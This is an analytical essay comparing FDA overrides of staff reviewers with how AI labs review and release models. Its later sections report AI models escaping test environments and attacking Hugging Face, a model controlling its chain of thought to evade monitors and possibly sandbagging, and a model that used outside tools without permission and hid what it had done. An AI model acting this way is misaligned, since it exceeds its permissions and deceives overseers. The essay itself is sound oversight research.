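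A committee can reject the answer that a leading question favours. In 2020, the FDA asked a committee about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug with conflicting trial results. The FDA began its question by citing "the understanding provided by the exploratory analyses", then asked whether it was reasonable to treat the more favourable trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes, but the FDA still approved the drug.

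Daval and Kesselheim want every meeting about an approval to include a standard yes-or-no question, so that the FDA's decision either follows the vote or goes against it. They also want each member to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, took the opposite view in February 2023, saying that committees should not produce "gladiator votes" and that full-time civil servants should decide on approval (quoted in Worst Pills, Best Pills). If a committee does not vote, the FDA cannot go on record as having overruled it, although officials may well learn more from a discussion than from a tally.

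### Which AI models get a full review

AI labs choose which models get a full review, partly by deciding which ones count as new enough. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, criticised OpenAI and other companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models.

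OpenAI's reason would be a good one if GPT-4.1 had no dangerous capabilities beyond those of the models OpenAI had already reviewed. Outsiders would need test results to check that, and OpenAI would normally publish them in a safety report. OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 internally, but without a report, any public record of reviewers' recommendations and release decisions will omit the model. A lab that released ten models and fully reviewed six could truthfully report that it had followed every recommendation, even if its reviewers would have questioned the other four.

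A safety review may also leave out new versions of an existing model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for updating its Preparedness Framework but objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, so a review of the original may be a poor guide to the product that customers use.

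Labs also decide whether to review models that only their own staff use. OpenAI's framework covers powerful agents deployed internally. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model when the company itself determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. They welcome this coverage because a model can be dangerous before its public release.

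If a lab does not review internal use, its reviewers may make their first recommendation after the lab has made its most important decision. Staff might use a model for months to write code or run experiments with access to sensitive systems before reviewers assess it for public release, which is too late to prevent any harm from that earlier use. If the reviewers then approve the launch, an outsider who counts only launches will record one recommendation and one matching decision, and will miss the earlier decision to use the model internally without review.

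### Changing the policy before a model meets it

A lab can also change the standard. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, so its reviewers could no longer object to a model on those grounds under the framework. OpenAI said it would deal with that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive.

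In the same revision, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, Goldman and Kahn reported. OpenAI's reasoning in the framework is that a rival's unprotected model would raise the overall level of danger, so its own safeguards could then reduce that danger by less. OpenAI can make an adjustment only if it acknowledges the change publicly, judges that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

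Critics expected competition to weaken the rules. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". The conditions, particularly the promise to announce any adjustment, partly address this objection. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, just after a competitor has launched a similar product.

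Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, it said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new version dropped that language and turned several requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these was protection strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model.

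Anthropic gave two main reasons. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old policy gave the company a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause. If this second argument is right, a clean record under the old policy was weak evidence, because leaders had nothing to override when reviewers avoided declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

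Williams and Freund worried most about the loss of the commitment to pause, because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies might weaken their policies without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the old commitment was more binding than it was. Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably, partly because Anthropic had kept its existing protections. They had already doubted that it would pause, and they preferred an open admission of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

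A change of policy can turn an override into an agreement without any change to the model. In the following example, a lab's policy requires strong protection against theft, and its next model does not have it:

| | Leaders keep the rule | Leaders relax the rule first |
|---|---|---|
| Protection the model has | Too weak under the rule | The same |
| Reviewers' recommendation | Do not release yet | Release |
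| Leaders' decision | Release | Release |
| Entry in the record | Override | Agreement |

The public faces the same risk in both columns. If the lab relaxes its rules whenever a model is about to break them, its leaders never have to override a reviewer's recommendation. Its modification rate will also be low, because reviewers have fewer changes to request.

### Comparing dated versions of a policy

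Outsiders can detect changes to a lab's written policy if they keep a dated copy of each version. For every release, they would check what the lab has published about the model against the policy in force at launch and the one in force a year earlier. If the release satisfies only the newer policy, the older one would have required stronger safeguards, a delay or an open override.

Williams and Freund used dated versions of Anthropic's policy to trace its exception for competitors. The original policy of September 2023 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic's commitment had therefore become much more conditional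 before February 2026, but many people noticed only when the company dropped the language about pausing.

The February rewrite also gives outsiders something specific to test. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the previous version required the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement and set a much higher threshold, a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic releases a model that falls between the two thresholds, an outsider can record that the old policy would have required a document that the new one does not.

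Comparing a lab's current standard with an earlier one can also count in the lab's favour. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI suspected that the model had reached the Critical threshold, but it kept its definition of Critical almost identical to the April 2025 version, so it had not moved the threshold to accommodate the model.

Comparing versions of a policy will not reveal changes in how a lab applies it. OpenAI's leaders could accept weaker evidence that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk without altering a word of the framework, and evaluators could raise the test score they treat as a warning. The date of a change is also weak evidence of its motive. Labs have good reasons to revise policies written for weaker models, so to judge the motive, an outsider would need to know what a lab had learned about its next model when it rewrote the rules. For example, outsiders cannot tell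 from the February 2026 date on Anthropic's policy which models its staff were testing at the time.

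## When FDA leaders overrule their own staff

FDA staff reviewers are a closer match for a lab's safety team than FDA advisory committees, whose members are outsiders who vote in public. Like a lab's reviewers, FDA staff advise their own employer in private, and their superiors can overrule them. The FDA must publish its reviews after approving a new drug, so outsiders can sometimes see the kind of disagreement that labs keep internal.

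### Eteplirsen

Eteplirsen is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal genetic disease that destroys boys' muscles. Patients make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. The manufacturer, Sarepta, designed the drug to restore some dystrophin in about 13 per cent of patients. The FDA could grant accelerated approval if the increase in dystrophin was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

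FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) contains memos from both sides of the decision. In the most reliable trial, dystrophin in 12 patients rose by an average of about 0.3 per cent of the normal level. Ellis Unger, who ran the office that would normally have made the decision, compared this to clearing a thirty-second of an inch from ten inches of snow. The review team unanimously recommended rejection, and the head of the Office of New Drugs agreed. The advisory committee had voted 7–6 against accelerated approval in April 2016, before Sarepta submitted that trial's results.

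Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them all. She accepted that the data were weak but argued that the FDA should tolerate more uncertainty when a disease is fatal and has no treatment, and that rejecting a drug that works is also a serious mistake. She also told the FDA's internal dispute board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", since without approval it would lack the money to keep studying this drug and similar ones.

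Woodcock told the board that she had leaned towards approval since 2014. On 4 May 2016, she told the staff that she disagreed with their conclusion, before she had seen drafts of their final reviews. Outsiders therefore know roughly what she intended before she read the staff's final advice, which they almost never know about a lab's chief executive. The staff probably changed the timing of her decision and the evidence behind it, though not the verdict. In May, Unger and other senior officials urged her to wait for more data, and in June the FDA asked Sarepta for the results that produced the 0.3 per cent figure. The agency had aimed to decide by 26 May but did not approve the drug until 19 September. A tally of recommendations and decisions would count this case as an override and leave out the staff's influence.

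Unger appealed in July. The dispute board, which could judge only the process, found that he had had an adequate chance to present his views and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. But the board called her early involvement "troubling" and feared that it had discouraged debate. When she circulated a draft of her decision, only three people commented, and only one seriously challenged her reasoning. Unger and another reviewer told the board that they had seen no point in arguing because she had already made up her mind. Anyone who read only those comments would have greatly underestimated the disagreement.

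The board urged the FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or ask an expert panel to do so. Its chair, Luciana Borio, added that she thought the data did not support approval. Califf deferred to Woodcock and wrote that he had found no reason to think outside pressure had unduly influenced her, Lincoln Daily News reported. He later said he did not think a political appointee should decide on individual products, according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). The appeal therefore ended without an independent ruling on the scientific question Unger had raised.

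### Aducanumab

Unlike the staff who reviewed eteplirsen, those who reviewed aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, disagreed with each other. Clinical reviewers in the FDA's neuroscience office favoured approval and the statisticians opposed it, so whether leaders overruled "the staff" depends on whose recommendation counts. A lab would face the same problem if its biology specialists were satisfied with a model but its cybersecurity specialists were not.

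Biogen had stopped two large trials in March 2019, after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Later analysis showed a benefit in one trial and none in the other. Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office, thought the favourable trial might be "a home run". But a statistical reviewer concluded in September 2019 that Biogen had not provided substantial evidence that the drug worked.

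*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by staff of two House of Representatives committees. FDA and Biogen staff had formed a working group to analyse the data. After the FDA's statisticians raised concerns, they were no longer invited to its meetings. The neuroscience office then wrote a briefing document with Biogen for the advisory committee, and the statisticians had only two or three days to comment on a draft. An internal FDA review found that the document did not give their view equal weight.

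No committee member voted in favour, but the vote concerned only standard approval. The FDA had told members that it was not considering accelerated approval, according to Axios' *Top FDA officials thought scant evidence was enough to approve Alzheimer's drug* (2021). The following April, after an internal council responded unfavourably to standard approval, the agency switched to the accelerated route, which let it rely on the drug's removal of amyloid plaques from the brain instead of proof that patients declined more slowly. At a meeting of senior officials on 26 April 2021, only the head of biostatistics argued for rejection, BioPharma Dive reported. The heads of the FDA's biologics and cancer centres supported approval, as did Dunn's office. The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June without consulting the committee again.

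Three committee members resigned in protest. A month after approval, the FDA narrowed the drug's label from everyone with Alzheimer's to patients with mild disease. In April 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen soon dismantled most of its sales operation for the drug, which is now off the market. The drug failed commercially long before the 2029 deadline for the trial meant to determine whether it worked, so its failure does not prove the statisticians right.

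Outsiders learned about the two disputes in stages:

| Document | When it became public | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen: committee votes | At the meeting, April 2016 | The advisers narrowly opposed approval |
| Eteplirsen: Califf's memo | Day of approval, September 2016 | Unger had appealed, and Califf had deferred to Woodcock |
| Eteplirsen: staff memos, appeal and board report | After approval, in the FDA's file | The reviewers were unanimous, and Woodcock had announced her view before seeing their final reviews |
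| Aducanumab: committee votes | At the meeting, November 2020 | No adviser accepted the main evidence for approval |
| Aducanumab: decision memos | Two weeks after approval, June 2021 | The statistical review opposed approval |
| Aducanumab: internal FDA review | December 2022, through the House investigation | The statisticians had been shut out of meetings and had little time to comment |

The FDA finished its internal review of the aducanumab process on 30 May 2021, eight days before it approved the drug, but the public did not see the findings for another 18 months. The FDA's routine publications showed who had disagreed, but outsiders learned how the neuroscience office had limited the dissenters' part in the process only through a congressional investigation with access to internal records.

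### How often FDA staff and leaders disagree

Eteplirsen and aducanumab are famous because they were unusual. For a more representative picture, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, searched the published files on all 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They found a recorded disagreement in 42 files (24 per cent):

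| Subject of the disagreement | Files | Share of 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve the drug | 12 | 7% |
| Which patients it was for | 10 | 6% |
| Other terms of approval, such as warnings, further studies or label wording | 35 | 20% |

Some files appear in more than one row. Disagreements over other terms of approval were about three times as common as disagreements over approval itself, so an outsider who looked only for overridden verdicts would miss most of the disagreements.

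The 7 per cent figure includes disputes between reviewers from different specialities, so it is not the rate at which leaders overruled staff. In the disputes over approval, medical reviewers opposed the drug in five of the six instances that involved them, and statisticians in three of four. Division directors opposed it in one of nine and office directors in none of five. Leaders look much more lenient than their staff at least partly because the study covered only approved drugs. Whoever signs an approval has by definition favoured it, and any case in which staff wanted to approve a drug and a director refused would be missing from the sample.

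Dissent may also have affected the terms of approval. Of the 12 drugs whose approval was disputed, the FDA approved 11 with a requirement for further studies or a programme to manage risks. These conditions could be a concession to the dissenters, but MacGregor and colleagues do not report how often undisputed drugs had similar ones. They also warn that some disagreements may never have been recorded in the files.

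The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals, including aducanumab's. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identified three that the FDA had granted despite concerns from its reviewers, its advisory committees or both. They were for aducanumab, eteplirsen and a third drug, HPC, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025). The inspector general found no formal dispute or informal disagreement over the other 21. The controversy over aducanumab had prompted the inquiry, so three in 24 is not a reliable estimate of how often the FDA grants approvals despite such concerns. AJMC (2025) reported that in two of the three cases, FDA leaders had said the company might lose funding and stop its research.

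### Overrides in 2025 and 2026

Leaders in the two best-known cases approved drugs that staff wanted to reject, but more recent overrides have restricted products that staff wanted to approve more broadly. In May 2025, FDA reviewers planned to approve Covid-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna for everyone aged 12 and over. Vinay Prasad, the agency's top vaccine official, restricted both, according to Marshall Independent's *FDA vaccine official restricted COVID vaccine approvals* (2025). CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots* reported that the Novavax label covered only people aged 65 and over and others at risk of severe disease. Prasad argued that falling rates of death and hospitalisation had made the vaccines' possible harms more important. Although he had written that he disagreed with the reviewers, a health department spokesperson called the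 claim that he had overruled FDA scientists "a distortion of the facts" and said he had weighed all the evidence, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT.

A simple record of outcomes would show two approvals. The override is visible only in the difference between the label the staff planned and the one the FDA issued. Outsiders know what the staff planned because the FDA released the memos in July.

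According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Prasad overruled career staff again in February 2026 and refused to review Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine. The FDA reversed itself a week later, after Moderna proposed a revised plan with a further study in older adults. President Trump had also complained to the commissioner, according to a Politico report cited in *This Week at FDA*, so the reversal may have had little to do with the staff's advice.

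MacGregor's method would have missed the February override because the FDA creates no approval file for an application it refuses to review. The public found out because Moderna objected. An AI lab decides on its own releases, so if its leaders shelved a model that its reviewers had passed, there would be no outside applicant to object.

### Where the comparison fits AI labs and where it fails

FDA reviewers and a lab's safety staff both answer to the people who can overrule them. Woodcock's early signals discouraged her staff from arguing, and a chief executive who announces a launch date could easily have the same effect. But an FDA reviewer judges another organisation's product and can appeal through a formal process, while a lab's reviewer judges the employer's own product and may own shares in the company. The FDA is not fully independent of industry either, because drug companies' fees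 fund part of its work. One study reviewed by Forrest and colleagues linked the introduction of these fees to a 34 per cent fall in average review time and warned that dependence on them could lead to collusion.

The FDA is much more open about its approvals than AI labs are about their releases. Readers of its files can often compare what a named statistician, a physician and a director each recommended, whereas a system card gives the lab's agreed account. Like the labs, the FDA discloses less about products that never reach the market.

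The FDA also decides far more cases than a lab does. It approved about 35 new drugs a year in MacGregor's sample, while a lab may release only a few major models. If release disputes were as common at a lab as approval disputes were in those files, the lab would still have about an even chance of getting through ten releases without one. Ten releases without a dispute would therefore be weak evidence that the lab's reviewers never object.

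A law that FDA leaders cannot rewrite requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Unger could appeal to that law, while a lab's reviewer can usually appeal only to a policy that the company is free to change. The contrast is weaker in the hardest cases, because no regulation defines "reasonably likely", and Unger and Woodcock read the phrase very differently. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk gives its leaders similar discretion. Another difference is that the eteplirsen and aducanumab disputes were mainly about whether the drugs worked, while a lab's reviewers mainly ask whether a model could do serious harm.

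When the FDA delays a drug, it hurts the company and the patients, whereas a lab that delays a model loses its own revenue. Woodcock considered Sarepta's finances even though she had no stake in the company. Lab executives have a much stronger reason to think about money, so they may overrule cautious reviewers more readily than FDA leaders do. But they could also be more careful, because their company could be sued if the model causes harm.

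A lab can usually undo a release faster than the FDA can withdraw a drug. Unger complained in 2016 that the FDA had never succeeded in taking a drug off the market when a company failed to confirm its benefit after accelerated approval. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off within hours, so its leaders have a better argument for releasing it while some doubts remain. That argument fails if the lab publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because the lab cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Withdrawing a model also cannot reverse an attack someone has already carried out with it.

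### Whether the comparison is misleading

These differences could make the comparison misleading. An override at the FDA is meaningful because staff must reach their own written conclusion about someone else's product under a standard set by law. At a lab, developers, reviewers and executives can settle their disagreements before anyone writes a recommendation, and the company can change the standard if they cannot. Overrides might then be rare because the process prevents formal disagreement. An outsider who used the FDA's override rates as a benchmark could judge a lab careful because its reviewers stay silent, or reckless because they speak freely.

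This is a good argument against using the FDA's rates as a benchmark for AI labs. The FDA had disputes over approval in 7 per cent of files and went against 12 to 28 per cent of committee votes, but neither figure can show how often a lab's leaders should overrule their reviewers.

The methods used to study the FDA do not depend on those rates or on a lab's reviewers behaving like FDA staff. Dated memos showed that Woodcock had announced her view before the staff finished their reviews, and researchers could learn from comparing the same dates at a lab. They could record each specialty's opinion separately, so that one group's approval does not hide another's objection, as nearly happened to the statisticians who reviewed aducanumab. They could count disputes over the terms of release as well as the verdict, and check whether refused or abandoned products are missing from the sample.

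This method requires separate written opinions, and even the FDA may stop publishing them. By 2020, the agency was moving from separate reviews by each discipline and by agency leaders to a single integrated review of each drug. MacGregor and colleagues questioned whether the public would still be able to see internal disagreements.

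## What AI labs' release decisions show so far

Researchers who study the FDA can use hundreds of votes and published staff memos. For AI labs, only a handful of launches have public accounts of both what a safety review found and what the company did next. These accounts come from the company, an outside tester or a reporter. They seldom include who recommended what, and in most cases something other than the review could explain the company's decision.

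### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after pausing some training, delaying the model by several weeks and restricting its use for advanced cybersecurity work. An accident and a test result led to these steps, but the accident is much weaker evidence than the test result of the influence of OpenAI's safety review.

In the accident, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems and expanded monitoring. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer and did not restart a large one until 28 August. A company would probably do much of this after such an attack even if it never reviewed its releases.

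Soon afterwards, OpenAI determined from testing that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all the model's work with software tools, and paused internal projects that did not comply. It also introduced "blocking" tests of the model's behaviour before any internal use, and a period of restricted use before staff could widely use Astra as a coding agent.

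The Critical rating is some evidence that the assessment was more than a formality. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and gave it no guidance. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the public version's protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the public version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security company that tested the model, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used those results to argue for a High rating, which requires less of the company. It chose Critical, although this also let it present Astra as its first model at that level.

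Outsiders cannot measure the delay because OpenAI did not give its original launch date, but the restrictions are easier to check. The Next Web (2026) reported that, at launch, Astra refused to write demonstration attacks and companies had no access until an administrator switched it on. OpenAI planned to offer vetted security teams a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of requests for demonstration attacks and the Daybreak version 92 per cent.

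The corresponding figures for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 5 and 90 per cent, so the limit on demonstration attacks may have carried over from the older model. The new monitoring of customers' use of Astra was a clearer change. It can pause or end a task if the model seems to be acting without authorisation, and OpenAI wrote that it came at a "significant compute cost".

OpenAI also wrote in the system card, but not in its two posts about the launch, that an internal report on safeguards "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. An outsider can therefore record that the advisers and the decision-makers agreed about Astra. But OpenAI did not publish the recommendation, its date or any conditions attached to it. OpenAI could have published the same sentence if the group had found the safeguards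 insufficient in August and approved a stronger version later.

OpenAI used the same wording when it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. It added that the Safety Advisory Group had found enough evidence to recommend treating both as below the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. That judgment looks reasonable, since in a test on recently disclosed software flaws Sol succeeded in 5.5 per cent of cases and Luna in none, compared with 31.5 per cent for Astra. Both models got the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The review made no visible difference, though OpenAI may have chosen those earlier safeguards in anticipation of a review.

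### A finding that did not stop Astra

OpenAI's reviewers also found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Astra had much more control over that reasoning. When the models' chains of thought were of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to reason in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk in its chain of thought, then answered the question correctly.

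A model with this ability could also hide an attempt to underperform on a test. OpenAI admitted that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer also reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already underperforming on safety tasks it disliked.

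OpenAI gave reasons for releasing Astra anyway. The worrying results came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade the monitors, and the company had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. In simulated office work, Astra caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment, in 3.4 per cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regards good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer.

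A weakness of this argument is that good test results are less reassuring if a model can hide what it is doing during tests. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model often seemed aware it was in a simulation, but also attacked targets it had described as real.

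OpenAI did not necessarily override its safety reviewers when it released Astra. Williams expressed concern, but there is no public sign that he or the Safety Advisory Group recommended holding the model back. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for a model's capabilities but not for how easily staff can monitor it, so the finding did not automatically require a delay. The case shows that OpenAI will disclose a serious problem with a model and still release it.

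### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, and OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model had used outside tools and services without permission and tried to conceal what it had done, according to the summary of the Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in Gangwar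 (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The two problems are worse together, because users who get a false report may not discover that the model exceeded its instructions.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group on this model, and the news reports do not mention the group. Gangwar wrote only that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The group may have asked for stronger safeguards before executives dropped the model, or executives may have acted on the test results before the group met. The group cannot recommend a flat refusal, so the cancellation probably went further than any advice it could have given. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that "we need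 a way to determine how these decisions were made".

The reports do not give the model's scores either, so outsiders cannot tell what standard OpenAI applied. In the tests OpenAI published for the earlier Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a restriction in 64 per cent of runs and the earlier Astra in 19 per cent. On coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as the earlier Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been worse than the earlier Astra and still much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. If so, OpenAI had raised its standard. Jackson wrote that GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than "previous models", which suggests that it was worse than both, at least on deception.

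Several other motives could explain the cancellation, but each is convincing only if something relevant to it changed after OpenAI planned the October launch.

OpenAI already had a leading model, Astra, on sale and could wait to release another. That made it easier to cancel the successor, but OpenAI knew how recent Astra was when it scheduled the successor for October. Gangwar reported that OpenAI had also expected the new model to be much better at working without human help.

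A shortage of computing power could explain the cancellation, though none of the reports mentions one. On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, each with its own cloud computer. A company with too little capacity for its existing products would be unlikely to launch such a demanding one, but OpenAI might have cancelled the other launch to free capacity for dots.

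GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been a disappointing product, in which case safety would have been a more flattering reason to give. The reports include no results on its abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised the models the company released in November as giving better results with fewer output tokens, the units of text a model generates. That is consistent with GPT-6.1 Astra not being good enough commercially, but companies make similar claims about most new models.

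Public pressure is a more convincing alternative explanation because it had grown during September. Young (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* that, at the time of the cancellation, OpenAI was apologising for its response to breaches of Australian government systems by its AI. Jackson added that OpenAI had recently paused work on other models over similar concerns and had called for the industry to "pace" AI development. These circumstances gave OpenAI a good reason to be seen stopping a release.

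But the announcement also hurt OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected critics to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI also kept releasing other products. It updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 7 October, and on 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers another 6.1 model called Terra. Pressure to slow down can explain why OpenAI wanted to stop a launch, but the test results better explain why it stopped this one in particular.

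The internal tests therefore probably changed the decision, perhaps because outside pressure had made executives take bad results more seriously. If OpenAI had seen the same scores in the spring, it might have released the model with a warning in its system card. All public evidence for the test results still comes from OpenAI.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI stopped the release or delayed it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* suggests a delay, and Jackson reported that OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. GPT-6.1 Astra was planned for October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 Astra took its place, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new flagship model, depending on the planned release day. In that case, a list of cancelled models would exaggerate the effect by recording a complete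 stop.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI seems to have revised its deception tests soon after the cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published nine days later, lists a test called Blocker Deception that was not among the deception tests in the original Astra card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also includes the test. The timing suggests that OpenAI added it in response to GPT-6.1 Astra's failures, but OpenAI could have been developing it already.

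The new flagship was also more capable in a way that OpenAI's framework treats as dangerous. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The September Astra had been below High for self-improvement, so OpenAI did not solve its problem by releasing a less capable model. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests to judge whether OpenAI had fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

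An outside group documented one specific change to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological threats, tested several versions of the model before launch. Some versions had no separate filters for dangerous biological requests, so that testers could see what the model would refuse by itself. One of SecureBio's tests asks for help in evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

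| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | SecureBio sends preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions intended for launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

An early version without the filters rarely refused the screening-evasion requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. This is unusually good evidence that a review changed a model, because the reviewers were outsiders and tested the model before and after the change. But OpenAI might have fixed the problem without them, since the early version may have been unfinished.

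The change was also small. Versions with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout, so customers would have had one working layer of protection even if SecureBio had found nothing. The schedule limited how much more the review could have changed, because OpenAI would have had four days to fix the problem or postpone the launch if SecureBio's final report had contained a serious new finding.

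OpenAI's review led to a similar change to dots before launch. Testers posed as colleagues and online services to trick the agents into revealing sensitive information. OpenAI then changed the rules for when an agent must ask its user for confirmation, and repeated some of the tests. The company launched dots while still working on known vulnerabilities. It considered these acceptable because exploiting them would take elaborate preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. OpenAI is the only source for this account, and finding and fixing such faults is a normal part of software development.

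### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview when it launched the model on 7 April 2026. It offered the model through more than 40 partner organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and published a 244-page system card, according to NCT, a news site. In its public statements, Anthropic emphasised the model's ability to find unknown security flaws. In the card, it also disclosed that early versions had escaped from secured test environments without authorisation and had deliberately scored low on evaluations.

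Concern about misuse explains the restriction better than concern about the model's own behaviour. Choosing the customers keeps the model away from criminals, but a model that escapes from test environments could also escape at a partner's site. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to start with a small group, such as high running costs or the appeal of exclusive access. Its process also produces no separate recommendation to compare with the release decision.

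An outsider could easily mistake the release of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, for an override of safety advice. Before releasing the model in May 2025, Anthropic gave an early version to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Apollo advised against deploying that version inside or outside the company because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card on the day of the release, but the advice was about the early version, not the one Anthropic released.

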